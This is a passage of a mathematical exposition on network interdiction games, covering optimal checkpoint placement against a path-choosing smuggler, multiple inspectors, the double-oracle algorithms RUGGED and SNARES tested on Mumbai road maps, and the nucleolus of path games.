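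Against a single passer, inspecting the whole cut C earns the interceptor 1 − c(C). With perfect detection, Szeszlér's formula gives (1 − c(C))/|C| for an interceptor limited to one inspection in C. If each edge in the two-way example costs 0.4 to inspect, inspecting both edges at s earns 0.2, and inspecting one of them at random earns 0.1.

### Vertices that pay for their own protection

All these games have one interceptor in charge of the whole network. *Attack and interception in networks* (Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta, 2023) instead makes each vertex a player responsible for its own defence. Its motivating cases include the bomb that travelled through several airports in checked luggage before destroying Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988.

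The attacker, in the role of the passer, starts at vertex 0 and chooses both a target and a path to it. Each other vertex i chooses a probability x(i) of stopping an attack that reaches it, and pays x(i)²/2. An attack succeeds if it gets past the target and every vertex on the way. The attacker then gains the target's value b(i), and the target loses the same amount. A vertex gains nothing by stopping an attack on another vertex.

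The game is not zero-sum, because the attacker does not receive what the vertices spend. If one defender controlled every vertex, the total payoff would depend only on that defender's choices, so Szeszlér's argument about costs would apply again. The argument does not help with separate defenders, because their interests differ. Bloch and colleagues prove that the game still has exactly one Nash equilibrium when no two targets have the same value.

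In this equilibrium, an extra link can harm the attacker. Suppose the network is the line 0–1–2, with b(1) = 0.25 and b(2) = 0.8, and somebody adds a direct link from 0 to 2.

| | Line 0–1–2 | With the link 0–2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the attacker targets 1 | 0.115 | 0.128 |
| Probability that the attacker targets 2 | 0.885 | 0.872 |
| Probability that 1 stops an attack | 0.029 | 0.032 |
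| Probability that 2 stops an attack | 0.688 | 0.698 |
| Attacker's expected gain | 0.2428 | 0.2420 |

Bloch and colleagues report 0.2456 for the attacker's gain on the line, but their equations give 0.2428. With either figure, the gain falls when the new link is added. On the line, vertex 1 stops a few of the attacks meant for vertex 2. The new link bypasses this protection, so vertex 2 spends more on its own. The attacker targets vertex 1 slightly more often, and vertex 1 spends more too. The attacker would like to promise never to use the link, but the vertices have no reason to believe it. Bloch and colleagues compare the effect to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone's journey.

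In the cost-free game with a single interceptor, adding an edge cannot hurt the passer. The passer can ignore the new edge and be as safe as before, because inspecting it would catch nobody.

Bloch and colleagues also analyse a central defender who minimises the total loss of all the vertices on a line. With such a defender, adding a link from 0 to a vertex further along never harms the attacker. If the attacker targets every vertex with some probability both with and without central defence, central defence lowers the attacker's gain and the vertices' total loss. The first vertex may still object, because it has to spend more to protect those behind it. With three targets worth 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, its expected loss, including what it spends, rises from 0.116 to 0.197, so the others might have to pay it to take part. If the middle target is worth 0.78 instead, the first vertex's loss falls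 from 0.170 to 0.145.

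## Several inspections at once

An interceptor with k inspectors can watch several edges during the same crossing. The passer may then meet more than one inspector, so the payoff needs a more careful definition. One option is the expected number of detections, which is the sum of p(e) over the inspected edges on the path. Another is the probability of at least one detection. If detections are independent, this is

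1 − ∏ (1 − p(e)),

where the product runs over the same edges and includes an edge twice if two inspectors watch it. In the example, inspectors at s→b and b→t make 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 detections on average when the passer takes s→b→t, but they catch the passer with probability only 1 − 0.75 · 0.5 = 0.625.

Černý, Ling and colleagues (2024), in *Layered Graph Security Games*, use two motorists to illustrate the difference between counting every detection and counting only the first. Police can fine a speeding driver repeatedly, but they arrest a drunk driver only once. Smuggling is more like drunk driving, so the value below is the probability of at least one detection unless otherwise stated.

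### When the value is k/K

With one inspector, the interceptor watches each edge e of a minimum cut C with probability x(e) = (1/p(e))/K, where K is the capacity of C. With k inspectors, the interceptor can multiply these probabilities by k if k · x(e) is at most 1 for every edge of some minimum cut. The value of the game is then k/K.

The interceptor needs to send the inspectors to k different edges of C, covering each edge e with probability k · x(e). To do this, the interceptor represents each edge e by a segment of length k · x(e) and lays the segments end to end along a line from 0 to k. The interceptor then draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and inspects the edges whose segments contain u, u + 1, and so on up to u + k − 1. These edges are all different because no segment is longer than 1. Every path crosses C at some edge e, where the interceptor detects the passer with probability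 k · x(e) · p(e) = k/K. Inspectors elsewhere on the path can only increase the probability of detection.

The passer uses the same maximum-flow strategy as in the game with one inspector, so each inspector succeeds with probability at most 1/K. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the k inspectors succeeds is at most the sum of their individual probabilities, which is at most k/K. This half of the proof does not use the condition on k · x(e), so k/K is always an upper bound on the interceptor's probability of success. The passer can use this strategy without knowing how many inspectors there are.

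With perfect detection, x(e) is 1/c on every edge of a smallest cut, and the condition holds for every k up to c, which gives a value of k/c. With c or more inspectors, the interceptor covers the whole cut and catches everyone. Tsai, Yin and colleagues prove both guarantees for this case in *Strategic Security Placement in Network Domains with Applications to Transit Security*. In the network of 20 vertices with an edge between every pair, five inspectors have about two billion possible placements, but the value is 5/19.

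With imperfect detection, the condition limits k to K times the smallest detection probability on the cut. If there is only one minimum cut, the value is below k/K when k exceeds this limit. Suppose the value were still k/K. The interceptor's optimal plan would then make at least k/K detections on average on every path, so its inspection rates, divided by k, would be an optimal strategy for one inspector. Only one such strategy exists, so the plan would send an average of k · x(e) inspectors to each edge e. If k · x(e) is above 1 on some edge, two inspectors sometimes watch that edge and may both detect the same passer. The probability of catching a passer who uses the flow strategy is then lower than the average number of detections, which is at most k/K, so the value cannot be k/K.

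### Two inspectors in the example

In the example, K is 3. Doubling the single inspector's probabilities of 1/3 on a→t and 2/3 on b→t gives 2/3 and 4/3, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Two inspectors therefore cannot achieve the bound of 2/3, and the value depends on whether both may watch the same edge.

Suppose inspectors may share an edge. Two inspectors at b→t catch a passer there with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The table gives an optimal plan and the catch probability on each path.

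| Inspectors at | Probability | s→a→t | s→b→t | s→a→b→t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a→t and b→t | 3/5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b→t and b→t | 2/5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Overall | | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

The passer can take s→a→t with probability 1/5 and s→b→t with probability 4/5. Both placements in the table then succeed with probability 3/5, and no other placement succeeds with probability above 1/2. The value of the game is 3/5.

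If the inspectors must watch different edges, the optimal plan uses three placements.

| Inspectors at | Probability | s→a→t | s→b→t | s→a→b→t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a→t and b→t | 6/11 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| s→b and b→t | 4/11 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| a→b and b→t | 1/11 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Overall | | 6/11 | 6/11 | 6/11 |

The passer takes s→a→t with probability 1/11, s→b→t with probability 8/11 and s→a→b→t with probability 2/11. Each placement in the table then succeeds with probability 6/11, and the other seven pairs of edges succeed with probability at most 1/2. The value is 6/11, or about 0.545.

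One inspector now stays at b→t permanently and doesn't need to keep this secret. The other moves around and spends more than 40 per cent of the time watching an edge outside the minimum cut, which a single inspector would never do. The passer's strategy must now include the path s→a→b→t, which was optional against one inspector.

The values for both payoffs are:

| Payoff | Both may watch one edge | Different edges |
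|---|---|---|
| Expected number of detections | 2/3 | 7/12 |
| Probability of at least one | 3/5 | 6/11 |

The expected number of detections is easy to optimise because it depends only on how often the interceptor inspects each edge. The linear program for one inspector still works for k inspectors, but the inspection rates must add up to k, and if the inspectors must choose different edges, no rate can exceed 1. If inspectors may share an edge, the program's value is always k/K.

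A simple plan is for each inspector to draw an edge independently from the optimal strategy for one inspector. Each then detects the passer with probability at least 1/K, so the catch probability is at least 1 − (1 − 1/K)^k. In the example this is 5/9, slightly below the 3/5 that coordinated inspectors achieve. Tsai and colleagues prove an inequality which implies that, for k up to K, the simple plan achieves at least a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the upper bound k/K. This fraction is 3/4 for two inspectors and never less than about 63 per cent. Independent draws sometimes send two inspectors to the same edge, so the guarantee does not carry over when the edges must differ. In the example, the value under that restriction is 6/11, slightly below 5/9.

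### Correlated detection

With one inspector, the players only need to know how often the interceptor inspects each edge and how often the passer uses it, but with several, it also matters which edges the interceptor inspects together.

Suppose a journey has two stages, each with an upper and a lower edge, and detection is perfect. Two inspectors toss one coin to decide whether to watch both upper edges or both lower ones. Each edge is watched half the time, but the four routes are not equally dangerous. A traveller who uses both upper edges or both lower edges is caught with probability 1/2, while one who switches between upper and lower is always caught.

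| Route | Sum of the edge probabilities | If inspections were independent | True catch probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper, upper | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| lower, lower | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| upper, lower | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| lower, upper | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, which models sensors that watch for intruders. Once the sensors are in place, detections on different edges are independent, and an intruder who knows the layout can find the safest route with a shortest-path calculation. Edge e has length −log(1 − p(e)), which turns the product of escape probabilities into a sum. If the defender draws a whole layout at random and the intruder knows only the odds, detections on different edges become correlated through the hidden draw, and no edge lengths can represent the risk. In the example, the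 edges' escape factors would have to multiply to 1/2 on both the upper–upper and lower–lower routes, so all four factors would be positive. The mixed routes would then have a positive escape probability, but their true escape probability is 0.

The coin toss is a poor plan if the inspectors can go anywhere, because they could watch both edges of one stage and catch everyone. It makes more sense for a patrol that has to travel between edges. In a layered graph security game, both players choose paths through a network whose layers usually represent moments in time, and the interceptor succeeds by coming close enough to the passer. Černý and colleagues object that a defender who can inspect any edge is in effect "teleporting" there. One of their examples has the two-stage structure above, with a patrol that chooses the upper or lower side at the start and stays on it.

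The passer's only optimal strategy there is to toss a coin between upper–upper and lower–lower, which gives a catch probability of 1/2. A passer who tosses a new coin at the second stage takes a mixed route half the time, and the catch probability rises to 3/4. A passer who gets through the upper edge safely knows that the patrol is on the lower side and should avoid it. Choosing each edge along the way, with probabilities taken from a flow, was safe against one inspector but can fail here because it doesn't use this information.

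### Destinations of unequal worth

Police who guard several buildings may care more about some than others. The passer's gain is then the value of the chosen destination times the probability of reaching it. Merging the destinations into a single destination t no longer solves the game, because it treats them as equally valuable.

Tsai and colleagues wrote a small linear program for this case. It assigns an inspection probability to each edge and calculates the catch probability on a path as the sum over the path's edges. This sum is exact for one checkpoint with perfect detection but can be too high for several, because it double-counts a passer who meets two checkpoints.

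Their example has three parallel edges from s to a target worth 1, and one edge from that target to another worth 2. With two checkpoints, the program covers each parallel edge with probability 0.6 and the last edge with probability 0.2. The predicted gain for the attacker is at most 0.4, but no plan achieves this. The best plan limits the attacker to 4/9. It places the checkpoints on each pair of parallel edges with probability 2/9, and on the last edge together with each parallel edge with probability 1/9.

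A defender who follows the program's inspection rates does worse. 4/5 of the time, two of the three parallel edges have checkpoints, so an attacker who picks one of the three at random and heads for the second target gets through with probability 4/15 and gains 8/15. Jain and colleagues put this gain at 4/5 or more, but their general formula later in the same argument gives 8/15. The formula still supports their main point. If the second target is worth H, the defender loses at least H/6 with the program's rates, but only 2/3 by always guarding the last edge and one parallel edge chosen at random, so the ratio between the two losses grows without limit as H increases.

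Tsai and colleagues nevertheless prove that independent draws based on their program achieve at least 3/4 of the best possible result for two checkpoints. Both statements are correct because Tsai and colleagues count the value of all surviving targets, including those nobody attacked, while Jain and colleagues count the damage. The second measure is more informative for a planner who wants to limit damage.

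The experimental results also differ. On 1,000 random networks with at most 20 vertices, the program found the same solution as an exact method 84 per cent of the time. On a map of southern Mumbai with 45 intersections, Jain and colleagues found its solutions suboptimal in 90 per cent of trials. The average error was 215 units, and the average target was worth 500.

### What makes the problem hard

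Jain and colleagues prove that finding a best reply is NP-hard for both players, even with perfect detection, one origin and one destination. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class NP, which includes many problems in logic, scheduling and packing.

The interceptor must choose its edges jointly, which is hard. Each edge covers the paths that run through it, and finding k edges that together cover all the passer's likely paths is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

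The passer's problem is hard because each of the interceptor's plans covers a group of edges. The proof builds a network from a logical formula made of clauses in n variables. Every path takes one edge for each clause and then one for each variable, and each edge is labelled with a variable or its negation. The interceptor has 2n equally likely plans, one for each possible label, and each plan covers all the edges with that label. Every path runs into at least n plans, because it picks a label for every variable. It runs into exactly n only if it never uses both a variable and its negation, in which case its labels make the formula true. Finding the safest path would therefore settle whether the formula can be true.

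These results do not make the game itself hard. With one destination and perfect detection, a minimum cut still gives optimal strategies for any number of inspectors, and neither player has to compute a best reply to an arbitrary opponent. Hardness of the optimal strategies themselves needs some further feature:

- **Patrol routes.** In layered graph security games, Černý and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium is NP-hard if catching the passer twice counts only once, even when all destinations are worth the same. If every interception counts, both players can use flows and the game takes polynomial time.
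- **Budgets and several kinds of sensor.** Lin and colleagues prove that the defender's best announced mixed strategy is NP-hard to compute. They start from the knapsack problem, which asks how to choose items of different sizes and values when space is limited.

When destinations differ in value, Jain and colleagues prove that finding best replies is hard, but not that finding optimal strategies is. The results for imperfect detection are similar. In *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*, Bahamondes and Dahan (2024) prove that finding the defender's best reply is NP-hard even if all detectors are equally good, there is a single attack and no target is within range of more than two detectors. These theorems leave open whether the plain path game with several inspectors and independent, imperfect detections can be solved in polynomial time.

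### The double-oracle method

A large game may have an optimal strategy that uses only a few plans. The double-oracle method looks for those plans without listing the rest. McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced it in 2003, and Jain and colleagues adapted it to placing checkpoints, in an algorithm called RUGGED.

1. Start with a few inspection plans and a few paths.
2. Solve the small game in which the players may use only the plans and paths collected so far.
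3. Among all inspection plans, find the interceptor's best reply to the passer's mixed strategy from step 2.
4. Among all paths, find the passer's best reply to the interceptor's mixed strategy from step 2.
5. Add each reply that improves on the small game's value for its player, and return to step 2. If neither does, stop.

When the method stops, neither player can gain by using a plan or path outside the collection, so the strategies are optimal in the full game. It must stop because there are only finitely many plans and paths. In every round, the two replies also give bounds on the value of the game. The passer's reply gives the least the interceptor's current strategy can achieve, and the interceptor's reply gives the most the passer's current strategy can concede.

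Here is the method on the example with two inspectors on different edges, starting from the plan {a→t, b→t} and the path s→a→t.

| Round | Value of the small game | Interceptor's guarantee | Passer's guarantee | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | s→b→t |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 | {s→b, b→t} |
| 3 | 5/9 | 1/2 | 5/9 | s→a→b→t |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | {a→b, b→t} |
| 5 | 6/11 | 6/11 | 6/11 | nothing |

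The calculation uses only three of the ten possible plans. The small game's value rises and falls during the calculation because adding a plan can only raise it and adding a path can only lower it.

Steps 3 and 4 are the NP-hard problems described above. RUGGED solves them as integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each edge has a variable that is 1 if the plan or path includes that edge and 0 otherwise. Integer program solvers can take exponential time but often finish much sooner.

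### From southern Mumbai to the whole city

Jain and colleagues tested RUGGED on road maps of southern Mumbai, with attackers arriving by sea, as the real attackers did in 2008. The largest map had 252 intersections, at least 10^12 paths and about 10^10 ways to place four checkpoints. RUGGED solved it exactly, but took nine and a half hours.

Jain, Conitzer and Tambe (2013) presented a faster version called SNARES in *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks*. Most of the speedup comes from computing fewer exact best replies. SNARES first looks for any reply that is better than the current strategy and calls the integer-program solver only if it finds none.

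The interceptor's quick search is greedy. It picks the edge that prevents the most expected damage, discards the paths through that edge, and repeats until all k inspectors are placed. Each additional inspector prevents no more damage than the same inspector would if fewer others were already in place. Functions with this property are called submodular, and a classical theorem guarantees that the greedy choice prevents at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the damage that the best choice would.

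The passer's quick search is a version of Dijkstra's algorithm that records which inspection plans the path has already encountered. Unlike adding up edge probabilities, this avoids counting the same plan twice. The search may miss the safest path because it keeps only one path to each intersection.

SNARES also starts from a better collection, made up of inspection plans from a minimum cut around the most valuable target and, where possible, a short path that evades each plan. On random networks with 50 vertices, this start alone reduced the running time from 330 seconds to 77, and the quick replies alone reduced it to about 4.5. Starting from random checkpoints increased the running time to 435 seconds.

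The running times for four checkpoints in southern Mumbai were:

| Intersections on the map | RUGGED, 2011 | SNARES, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 33 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 129 | 3,140 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 252 | 34,345 seconds | 31 seconds |

The RUGGED times come from the 2011 paper, which used a desktop computer with 2 GB of memory, so the comparison is not exact. But hardware is unlikely to explain why the times differ by a factor of more than a thousand on the largest map, especially since they differ by a factor of only four on the smallest.

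SNARES could also solve the road network of the whole city, with 9,503 intersections and 20,416 streets.

| Checkpoints | 4 targets | 8 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 5 | 1,209 seconds | 7,289 seconds |
| 10 | 27 seconds | 130 seconds |
| 15 | 13 seconds | 101 seconds |

Solving the game with five checkpoints took far longer than with one or fifteen. Jain and colleagues expected this pattern from earlier work on security games. It also fits the minimum-cut result, since an interceptor with enough inspectors to cover a whole cut has few choices left to make. Network size is therefore a poor predictor of running time. *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games*, a later paper on shrinking road networks before solving them, also reports that running times vary greatly with the number of targets and checkpoints.

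### Adding imperfect detection

RUGGED and SNARES assume that a checkpoint never fails. In the example, an interceptor who believed this would place two inspectors on s→a and s→b and expect to catch everyone. The true catch probability would be 1/4, less than half of the 6/11 that correct planning guarantees.

*Network Security Games with Probabilistic Evasion* (2017) extends the double-oracle method to several defended edges with imperfect detection. Unlike the path game, its model gives undefended edges a risk of their own and lets targets differ in value. On random networks of 15 and 20 vertices, plans that assumed perfect detection achieved on average only about half of the possible improvement over no defence. In a specially built network, the loss from this assumption can be arbitrarily large.

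In *A double oracle algorithm for allocating resources on nodes*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2018) place police at intersections and give them a detection probability. Like SNARES, their algorithm combines greedy replies with exact ones. Like Jain and colleagues' game, theirs has targets to protect. With a single destination, splitting each vertex in two extends the k/K rule to this setting, under the same condition. In the earlier vertex example, with detection probabilities of 0.4 at a and 0.8 at b, K is 3.75. The rule would give two inspectors a value of 8/15, but the condition fails at a. If the inspectors must stand at different vertices, one stands at a and the other at b, so the passer takes s→a→t and the value is 0.4.

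Bahamondes and Dahan's game is more abstract. A defender places detectors at locations, each detector covers a set of components, and an attacker chooses which components to attack. The payoff is the expected number of undetected attacks. Bahamondes and Dahan point out that Washburn and Wood's game fits this description if the locations are edges and the components are whole paths. The two-inspector example with different edges also fits, with five locations, three components, two detectors and one attack, and the expected number of undetected attacks is 5/11. Unlike the path game, theirs allows several coordinated attacks, for instance by a criminal organisation that uses several routes at once.

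Bahamondes and Dahan solve it by column generation, which resembles the double-oracle method but adds new plans only for the defender. It doesn't need to add plans for the attacker, because one probability per component fully describes the attacker's strategy. In the path game, however, this means listing every path. They therefore recommend their approach for networks with "a reasonable number of paths", as in many illicit supply chains. A city's street network has too many paths for this approach.

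Their approximation guarantees are also weaker than the 63 per cent for SNARES, because they compare escapes instead of catches. If the best plan catches 99 per cent of passers, a plan that catches 63 per cent as many lets about 37 per cent escape instead of 1 per cent. Guaranteeing a fixed percentage of the best catch rate therefore doesn't limit how many times more passers escape than under the best plan.

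The intrusion-detection model of Lin and colleagues differs most from the path game. The defender chooses the type of sensor for each edge and whether to process the sensor's data on the spot or on a server, subject to limits on cost, server load and false alarms. Intruders can attack several targets at once or stay away, and they lose something if a sensor detects them. One side's gain need not equal the other's loss, so the defender can do better by announcing a mixed strategy in advance than by moving at the same time as the intruders, although announcing it makes no difference in the zero-sum path game.

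Lin and colleagues also build up a small game step by step, but use quick searches for both players instead of an exact solver. On instances small enough to check by listing every strategy, the defender's payoff differed from the full solution by less than 0.5 per cent on average, on a normalised scale. On larger networks the method offers no such assurance, because it stops when its searches find no improvement, and a better layout or a safer route may still exist.

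## Choosing among optimal inspection strategies

An interceptor with one inspector and perfect detection often has many optimal strategies. In the example network, these strategies form a triangle with one corner for each smallest cut, and each guarantees a catch probability of 1/2. Cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should divide what its members earn together, offers a way to choose one of these strategies.

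### Dividing a reward among edges

Suppose each edge has a different owner, and the owners earn a reward of 1 by connecting s to t. The value of a coalition, which is any group of owners, is the reward it can earn alone. This is 1 if its edges contain a path from s to t and 0 otherwise. Aziz and Sørensen call this the Edge Path Coalitional Game. They also define a vertex version, in which the players own vertices.

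A division of the reward gives each edge e a share x(e) ≥ 0, and the shares add up to 1. The core is the set of divisions that give every coalition at least its value, so that no coalition gains by leaving. In most networks the core is empty. If two paths have no edge in common, the owners of each path's edges could earn 1 on their own, and a reward of 1 cannot satisfy both groups. The core is nonempty only when c = 1, and its divisions then share the reward among the edges that every path uses.

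When the core is empty, the least core is the usual substitute. The shortfall of a coalition is its value minus its total share, and a division belongs to the least core if it makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. Only paths matter here. A coalition without a path has value 0 and cannot fall short, and adding spare edges to a path never increases the shortfall. The problem is therefore to minimise ε subject to

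x(P) ≥ 1 − ε for every path P,

with non-negative shares that add up to 1. Writing w for 1 − ε turns this into the interceptor's linear program. The least-core divisions are exactly the optimal inspection strategies, with shares in place of probabilities. Since the largest possible w is 1/c, the worst shortfall is 1 − 1/c, which is 1/2 in the example. In the vertex version it is 1 − 1/κ.

The two problems agree because paths whose owners receive little correspond to paths on which the passer runs little risk. Other ways of dividing the reward need not give optimal inspections. The Shapley value, for instance, adds the edges in random order and credits the edge that completes the first path. In the example it gives 17/60 each to s→a and b→t, 1/5 each to s→b and a→t, and 1/30 to a→b. An interceptor who used these shares as inspection probabilities would guarantee only 29/60, partly because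 inspecting a→b is wasted effort.

### Why costs cannot stand in for detection probabilities

Aziz and Sørensen also study owners who charge for the use of their edges. A coalition that can connect s to t then has a value of r, the reward, minus the cost of its cheapest path. Costs and detection probabilities both make edges unequal, so one might expect the least core with costs to match the interceptor's game with imperfect detection. Aziz and Sørensen state that it does not, without giving a reason. The path inequalities supply one:

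- For the interceptor, the sum of p(e) · x(e) over the edges of P must be at least w.
- For the owners, x(P) must be at least r − c(P) − ε, where c(P) is the total cost of P.

A detection probability multiplies the share of an edge, whereas a cost lowers the amount that the owners of a whole path can demand.

If two parallel edges from s to t have detection probabilities 1 and 0.5, the interceptor inspects them with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. With a reward of 1, the least core gives the same shares if the first edge costs 1/3 to use and the second costs nothing. Adding a third parallel edge with detection probability 0.5 changes the interceptor's probabilities to 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, and the first edge must then cost 1/5 for the shares to match. The cost that corresponds to a given detection probability therefore depends on the rest of the network, so with a fixed reward no rule can convert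 detection probabilities into costs edge by edge.

Imperfect detection is easier to handle when there are no costs. As before, an edge with detection probability 0.5 can be treated as two parallel lanes with perfect detection. If each lane has its own owner, the least core of the two-edge network gives 1/3 to each of the three lanes, which matches the interceptor's strategy.

### The nucleolus

All least-core divisions have the same largest shortfall. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is the only division that minimizes the largest shortfall, then the next largest, and so on through all the coalitions. It belongs to the least core, so it is an optimal inspection strategy.

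A network with 30 edges has over a billion coalitions, but Fang and colleagues show that only single edges and paths matter when c is at least 2. Each optimal strategy x gives a value x(e) for every edge e and a value x(P) − 1/c for every path P. The following steps use these values to find the nucleolus.

1. Ignore every number that is the same under all the remaining strategies.
2. Make the smallest of the other numbers as large as possible, and keep only the strategies that achieve this.
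3. Repeat until one strategy remains.

In the example, let p and q again be the probabilities of inspecting s→a and s→b, with q ≤ p, which leaves 1/2 − p for a→t and 1/2 − q for b→t. The edge a→b always has probability 0 and the two short paths always have total 1/2, so the choice depends only on the other four edge probabilities and p − q, the amount by which the total on s→a→b→t exceeds 1/2. Since q, p − q and 1/2 − p add up to 1/2, the smallest of them is at most 1/6, and it reaches 1/6 only when all three are equal, at p = 1/3 and q = 1/6. The nucleolus therefore inspects s→a and b→t with probability 1/3 each, and s→b and a→t with probability 1/6 each.

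### What the nucleolus gains from mistakes

An early version of Aziz and Sørensen's paper, in the workshop proceedings *Cooperative Games in MultiAgent Systems* (Airiau, Bachrach and Wooldridge, 2011), describes the nucleolus as the optimal strategy that "maximizes the potential extra payoff" when the passer makes a mistake. The example shows that whether this is true depends on what counts as a mistake. The table gives catch probabilities. In the last column, the passer takes s→a→t but also sends a scout along s→b, and catching either counts as a success.

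| Inspection strategy | s→a→t or s→b→t | s→a→b→t | s→a→t, with a scout on s→b |
|---|---|---|---|
| s→a or s→b, equally | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| s→a or b→t, equally | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a→t or b→t, equally | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nucleolus | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If the passer's only possible mistake is to take s→a→b→t, the interceptor should toss a coin between s→a and b→t, which always catches a passer on that path. The nucleolus catches that passer with probability only 2/3, because it takes into account every coalition of edges that connects s to t, including those with more edges than a path needs. Under the nucleolus, every such coalition has a catch probability of at least 2/3, except the two short paths, with or without a→b. No other optimal strategy guarantees as much.

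*Wiretapping a hidden network* (2009) studies a related game in which a wiretapper taps one edge and a hider chooses a set of edges that connects all the vertices. The hider may include more edges than necessary, and so can choose any winning coalition in the corresponding cooperative game. The nucleolus of that cooperative game is an optimal strategy for the wiretapper, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds it.

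The later preprint of Aziz and Sørensen's paper wrongly calls the nucleolus an optimal strategy of the passer, which gains when the interceptor makes a mistake. The nucleolus's shares are probabilities of choosing each edge, and the interceptor chooses the edge.

### A series-parallel network

Aziz and Sørensen compute the nucleolus for undirected series-parallel networks. A series-parallel network is either a single edge or two smaller series-parallel networks joined end to end (in series) or side by side (in parallel).

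For example, suppose two parallel edges lead from s to a vertex m. From m, the passer can reach t by a direct edge or by a route of two edges. The three smallest cuts have two edges each, so the value is 1/2. One cut consists of the two parallel edges, and the other two each combine the direct edge with one edge of the two-edge route.

The four paths form two pairs, and the two paths in each pair together use each of the five edges once. Their inspection probabilities therefore add up to 1, and under an optimal strategy each path gets 1/2. So the two parallel edges have the same probability, u, and the direct edge and the two-edge route each have a total of 1/2 − u.

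Since no path gets more than 1/2, only the edge probabilities can still be improved. The probabilities of one parallel edge and the two edges of the longer route add up to 1/2, so the smallest of the three is at most 1/6. The nucleolus therefore gives 1/6 to each parallel edge and each edge of the longer route, and 1/3 to the direct edge.

Under any optimal inspection strategy for this network, a passer who keeps to a single path is equally likely to be caught on every path, and so cannot make a mistake. The same is true of all series-parallel networks, since each path crosses each smallest cut exactly once. In the networks for which Aziz and Sørensen compute it, the nucleolus therefore has an advantage only against passers who use spare edges. If a passer takes the direct edge and sends a scout onto the two-edge route, the catch probability rises from 1/2 to at least 2/3 under the nucleolus,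 but stays at 1/2 if the interceptor tosses a coin between the two parallel edges.

The nucleolus happens to be an equal mixture of the smallest cuts both here and in the earlier example. But if a two-edge route replaces the direct edge from m to t, the network has five smallest cuts. An equal mixture of them gives each parallel edge 1/10 and each of the other four edges 1/5, while the nucleolus gives each of the six edges 1/6.

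### The published proof

Aziz and Sørensen's algorithm splits a series-parallel network into parts and combines their nucleoli. Let c′ and c″ be the numbers of edges in the parts' smallest cuts, and let m′ and m″ be the smallest positive shares in their nucleoli.

- **In parallel**, the first part receives a fraction c′/(c′ + c″) of the reward.
- **In series**, if c′ and c″ differ, the part with the smaller cut receives the whole reward.
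- **In series with c′ = c″**, the first part receives a fraction m″/(m′ + m″), which makes the smallest positive shares in the two parts equal.

In the example, the parallel edges alone would get 1/2 each, so m′ = 1/2. In the second stage alone, the direct edge would get 1/2 and each edge of the longer route would get 1/4, so m″ = 1/4. The first stage therefore receives a third of the reward, which gives the shares found above.

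The preprint introduces a proof with two cases but includes only the series case. The workshop version gives the parallel case, with the argument that every path must have the same total, 1/(c′ + c″), and that this fixes how much each part receives. The preprint also misprints the second-largest shortfall in the series case, which should be 1 − 1/c′ − m′m″/(m′ + m″), or 1/3 in the example.

Both versions assume that each part keeps its own nucleolus, scaled down, and justify this only by citing general properties of the nucleolus. The assumption can be proved directly. Once the strategy is optimal, only the shares of single edges in a series-parallel network can still improve. For any fixed split of the reward between the parts, improving the worst shares in one part does not affect the other, so the best arrangement within each part is that part's own nucleolus. The theorem is sound once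 this step and the parallel case are added.

### Networks of any shape

In 2011, Aziz and Sørensen left the nucleolus of path games on general networks as an open problem. Fang and colleagues solved it four years later for the edge and vertex games, on both directed and undirected networks. They compared the path game with the simple flow game, in which a coalition's value is the largest number of edge-disjoint paths it contains. If c is at least 2, multiplying every share in the path game's nucleolus by c gives the flow game's nucleolus, for which Deng, Fang and Sun had already found a polynomial-time algorithm.

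For the vertex game, Fang and colleagues split the vertices as before and give each internal edge to the vertex's owner. The original edges become public, so any coalition may use them. An algorithm by Potters, Reijnierse and Biswas then finds the nucleolus. The algorithm requires a smallest cut that contains no public edges, which exists here as long as no edge leads directly from s to t.

Lu and colleagues removed this requirement in 2026, so their polynomial-time algorithm also covers flow games whose core is empty. In each round, the algorithm finds the coalition with the largest shortfall among those whose total share can still change. It does this by starting from a minimum-cost flow and finding the lowest-cost rerouting that leads to such a coalition. This extension is not needed when the interceptor cannot inspect some edges, because replacing each of those edges with enough parallel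 copies gives a minimum cut that excludes them, unless some path consists entirely of such edges.

These algorithms require every edge to have capacity 1. Deng and colleagues proved that finding the nucleolus of a flow game is NP-hard when capacities are unequal. Imperfect detection also makes the capacities 1/p unequal, but their result does not imply that refining the interceptor's strategy is equally hard, because a coalition's value in the flow game is the total flow it can carry, while the interceptor's payoff depends on one path.

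### Hiding on a cut

In *Network Disconnection Games* (Baïou and Barahona, 2016), the hidden player is an attacker who chooses a cut instead of a path and occupies all its edges, blocking all traffic from s to t. An inspector, acting for the network's owner, checks one edge. If edge e is in the attacker's cut, inspecting it detects the attacker with probability p(e).

Now suppose the attacker chooses a cut instead of a path. If each edge e has length 1/p(e) and λ is the length of a shortest path from s to t, the value of the game is 1/λ. The inspector plays optimally by checking each edge e of a shortest path with probability (1/p(e))/λ. Every cut contains at least one edge of this path, so the inspector detects the attacker with probability at least (1/p(e))/λ · p(e) = 1/λ.

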